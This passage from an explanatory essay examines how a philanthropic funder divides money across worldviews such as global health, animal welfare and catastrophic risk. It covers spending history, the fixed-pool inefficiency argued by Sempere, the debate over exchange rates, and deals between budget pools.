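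Another of Karnofsky's examples is harder to reconcile with a fixed exchange rate. Suppose a funder values hens enough to judge that a dollar spent on hen campaigns does as much good as providing 5 years of human life. The campaigns could absorb its whole budget. Then someone finds a treatment for a rare disease that would provide 2 million years of human life for $1 million, a thousand times more than health grants usually achieve. At the funder's rate, paying for the treatment instead of the campaigns would mean a net loss equivalent to 3 million years of human life. Karnofsky still thought there was a strong intuitive case for paying. Anyone who agrees either doubts the rate or thinks it leaves out a reason to fund exceptional opportunities.

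Alexander Berger, who now runs the organization, made the point less formally in an interview quoted in *Statistical foundations for worldview diversification*. He found the internal logic of many causes compelling but "a little bit totalizing," and was not ready to commit fully to it. A single utility function could represent that caution as risk aversion, but Karnofsky wanted the organization to be neutral about risk. Coefficient Giving still argues that philanthropists should accept big risks for a bigger expected impact, because they cannot go bankrupt in the way investors can.

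### Where the money went

Spending did not follow the proportions Karnofsky had expected in 2018. Berger reports in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that about 70 percent of all funding through 2022 went to global health and wellbeing, a portfolio that includes farm animals, and only about 30 percent to work on the long-term future.

This doesn't prove that the organization abandoned its plan, because the plan covered all the money the donors would ever give and they had spent only part of it. Berger explains that long-term spending was limited mainly by the number and size of good opportunities. But that means the split through 2022 depended on the available opportunities as well as on how credible each worldview seemed.

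The organization reviewed the split at the end of 2022, after its available assets had fallen by about half in a year and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been a major funder of work on global catastrophes, had collapsed. Berger (2024), in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, reported the conclusion that additional money should go toward preventing catastrophes if the organization could find good enough opportunities. He reasoned as someone with a single ordering would. He usually assumes that when a field loses 1 percent of its funding, the next dollar there does about 1 percent more good. The FTX collapse had cut the funding he expected for catastrophe prevention by more than half, so he thought the next dollar would do more than twice as much good as before.

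The decision took time to show up in the grants. Berger wrote that the expansion in 2023 was mostly in staff and grants to prevent catastrophes had not yet risen much. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that funding for technical research on AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025.

Total giving in 2025 was over $1 billion. Coefficient Giving's *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026) puts the amount for people and farm animals at over $400 million. If the two figures count grants in the same way, the share for global health and wellbeing fell from about 70 percent to about 40 percent. Outsiders can't easily check this. According to a comment on *Historical EA funding data 2025 update*, the organization's public database may be missing as much as half of its 2025 spending on catastrophic risks. A reader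 of *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* complained that Berger had not explained how the health and wellbeing portfolio was divided between people and animals.

The record is much clearer for grants to the programs that GiveWell recommends, and it shows how far announcements and decisions can diverge.

| Period | Announced in advance | Decided later |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | | $300 million |
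| 2022 | $500 million, tentatively | $350 million |
| 2023 to 2025 | $500 million for 2023, tentatively | $300 million for all three years |
| 2026 | $175 million | A near-term commitment of $1 billion |

The tentative figures come from Berger (2021), *2021 Allocation to GiveWell Top Charities*. The following summer, after the stock market fell, Berger and Favaloro (2022), in *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell's Recommended Charities in 2022*, reduced the first figure to $350 million. Berger and Oehlsen (2023), in *Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations for the Next Few Years*, attributed the much larger cut in 2023 to lower assets, the shift toward catastrophic risks and the discovery of better opportunities elsewhere in global health.

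These changes had raised the standard a health grant had to meet. In July 2022, a dollar had to do at least as much good as giving about $1,100 to $1,200 to someone who earned $50,000 a year. By October 2023, the figure was just over $2,000, which meant a grant had to provide a year of healthy life for about $50. The change especially affected GiveWell because other donors could pay for its best programs. The additional programs that Berger and Oehlsen would fund were close to the old standard, so a modest increase ruled many of them out.

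GiveWell had expanded its search for programs in 2021, when it expected more money than it eventually got. It did not expect the funder's support to continue after 2025. But the funder then re-examined its estimates and concluded that GiveWell's additional programs were about as cost-effective as the funder's other health grants. According to GiveWell, this conclusion and an increase in the donors' assets helped persuade the funder to renew its support. GiveWell announced $175 million for 2026, and in July of that year, its *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) announced the larger sum.

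### When fixed pools waste money

Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, argued that a funder who gives each cause a fixed amount every year will value the same goods differently from one year to the next. Suppose a funder could move $1 million between a health pool and an animal pool. The table shows what the money would achieve in each.

| | Health pool | Animal pool |
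|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 300 lives saved | 2 million hens helped |
| Year 2 | 200 lives saved | 4 million hens helped |

If the pools stay fixed, the funder spends the animal pool's $1 million on hens in the first year and the health pool's $1 million on saving lives in the second, which saves 200 lives and helps 2 million hens. If the funder instead moves $1 million from animals to health in the first year and moves it back in the second, it saves 300 lives and helps 4 million hens. This outcome is better by the standards of both worldviews.

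The fixed pools also imply inconsistent exchange rates. The funder treats a life as worth at most about 6,700 hens when it helps 2 million hens instead of saving 300 lives, but at least 20,000 hens when it saves 200 lives instead of helping 4 million hens. This is the same mistake as in the Monday and Tuesday trades, and the fungibility theorem explains why a single set of weights would avoid it.

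Sempere recommends estimating how much the funder values each good relative to the others, and moving money until the last dollar spent in each area does the same amount of good. He admits that he knows little about how the organization works internally and that its system is probably more sophisticated than the one he criticizes. He also acknowledges that the necessary estimates don't exist yet. Researchers can measure the effects of health programs fairly well, but estimates for animals are at an early stage, and those for speculative work on the long-term future are very rudimentary. He thinks better estimates would cost less than $10 million, which is little for a funder with billions.

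The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied in the comments on *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* that the waste comes from fixing the budget each year, and would occur even with one worldview. Each pool could avoid it by moving its own money between years. In the example, the health pool could spend $1 million of its second-year budget in the first year, and the animal pool could save $1 million of its first-year budget for the second. This would again save 300 lives and help 4 million hens, without anyone having to weigh the value of one pool's goods against the other's.

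Sempere accepted this point but still disliked having exchange rates that depend on circumstances. He imagined a world with only one koala left. The whole budget of an animal pool would be spent on the koala, even if the money could do far more for people. The commenter MichaelStJules answered that this would happen only if the pool represented a cause. If it represented a worldview in which both animals and people matter, the money would go to people once there was little left to do for animals. The 2018 plan had a pool of this kind, and Sempere conceded.

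They also disagreed about whether a funder has a true exchange rate to discover. Sempere found it hard to believe that a single donor would want to pass up a change that was better by every standard he cared about. Ngo replied that one person can have several parts or hold several worldviews, and that dividing the money was close to how he would answer what he valued. Sempere thought people could estimate their values by introspection, much as they estimate probabilities. MichaelStJules objected that this assumes they have one coherent set of values to find.

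Holding several worldviews wouldn't excuse the donor's loss in the example, because both worldviews would prefer to avoid it. But it would explain why the donor might want to avoid the loss by trading or saving instead of adopting a single exchange rate.

Another commenter, Karthik Tadepalli, defended fairly steady budgets, arguing that animal welfare groups could hardly keep running if the field's funding went from $100 million to $20 million and then to $300 million. Sempere suggested adjusting the pools every few years instead. A funder with one ordering would face the same problem and could take the damage from sudden cuts into account. GiveWell also discovered that separate pools didn't guarantee stability.

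### Deals between pools

A funder that keeps its pools separate can still allow deals between them when both would gain. Two pools can compromise on a shared project, like the solar farm that settled the dispute over the dam. Suppose each has $100 and returns do not diminish. Together they can give the shared project $200, whereas each could give its own favorite only $100. The deal is worthwhile if, by each pool's standards, the shared project does more than half as much good per dollar as that pool's favorite. Preventing pandemics might qualify, because it protects people alive today as well as future generations.

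Agreements between pools can also limit the harm each does to the other's goals. People tend to eat more meat as they become richer, so a program that raises incomes may lead to more animals on factory farms. The health pool could exclude the programs most likely to have this effect if the animal pool excluded campaigns that would burden the world's poorest people. Alternatively, the health pool could still fund its top program and offset the harm by also funding efforts to promote plant-based food.

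Other deals depend on the future. Suppose the catastrophe pool expects rapid progress in AI and the health pool does not. The health pool could hand over money now in return for a larger repayment if progress stalls. Even if they agreed about AI, the catastrophe pool might borrow because it thinks the next few years matter most. In either case, the health pool risks not being repaid, because the catastrophe pool may run short of money or decide that a new emergency matters more than its debts. If the catastrophe pool achieves a great deal with the money, the donors may also become more confident in that worldview and reduce the health pool's share.

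Ngo raised a related worry that if the AI pool's managers became more alarmed every year, they could keep borrowing from the animal pool and promising to repay when the danger passed. This could weaken the protection that the donors wanted from separate pools, which they created partly to shield each worldview in case another turned out to be badly wrong. Ngo suggested that the AI pool's managers should specify in advance what would make them more or less alarmed.

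The 2018 plan included a deal of this type. The long-term pool would get more money if the risk that civilization would permanently collapse within a century turned out to be above one level, and the other pools would get more if it was below another. The plan left both levels blank, so donors could describe almost any later shift as fulfilling the deal. In the review that began in 2022, staff made a recommendation to Tuna and Moskovitz, who had the final say. A decision like that may be wise, but it counts as a deal only if an advocate of the worldview that loses money would have agreed to the terms.

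Rethink Priorities, a research organization, has built a moral parliament tool that represents worldviews as moral theories, such as utilitarianism and Kantianism, and offers several methods of allocating a budget among them. One method gives each theory a share in proportion to the user's credence in it, and bargaining can then change the result. Even if three worldviews each start with a third of the money, most of it might go to one worldview's projects if the other two were expected to gain from lending or compromising.

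### Would one ordering have done better?

Coefficient Giving estimates that its grants for proven health programs have saved over 100,000 lives and that its work has improved the lives of more than 3 billion farm animals. These figures suggest that neither pool wasted its money, but they don't show that dividing the money was better than concentrating it. A funder that cared mainly about hens could have helped more hens and saved fewer human lives. Whether that would have been worse depends on how much hens' welfare counts relative to human lives, which is disputed.

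A fairer test would look for changes that every worldview would have welcomed. For each pool and year, the funder could publish what the last grant it approved was expected to achieve and what the best one it rejected would have achieved. Anyone could then check for losses like the one in Sempere's argument. If those losses were large and foreseeable, the policy did worse than a single ordering would have. If they were small, or if avoiding them would have required constant upheaval, that would count in the policy's favor.

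The health grants allow a rough version of this test over time. The standard rose from about 1,150 to just over 2,000 between July 2022 and October 2023. Ignoring investment gains and losses, a dollar held back from the weakest grants of 2022 could have done about 1.7 times as much good a year later. But in the summer of 2022, few people expected FTX to collapse, as it later did. This loss also arose within one worldview, so it supports Ngo's point about moving money between years more than a common scale for lives and hens.

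The history of AI safety provides some evidence for option value. In 2019 the organization gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, which trains AI safety researchers and now takes around 100 people at a time. In the 2025 letter, Berger admits that he initially doubted that work on AI risk was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. If the whole organization had followed his ranking at the time, it might have entered the field later and found it harder to expand. But Berger chose the example knowing how it turned out, and a funder with a single ordering could also have made small grants to learn about a new field.

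The organization has never kept worldviews as separate in practice as in its philosophy. Coefficient Giving says it has long tried to make the last dollar equally useful "within and sometimes across cause areas," which requires some way of comparing them. Yet it doesn't follow a single ranking even within global health. Berger and Oehlsen expected about 75 percent of their 2024 health and wellbeing spending, excluding GiveWell's programs, to come from budgets they had already promised to program officers, and thought some of those grants would fall below the official standard.

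They considered GiveWell much closer to the ideal of ranking every grant by cost-effectiveness and funding them in order until the money runs out. GiveWell's list contains only programs that help people, however, so we cannot tell from its results how a funder would have done by ranking bed nets, hen welfare and catastrophe prevention on a single list.
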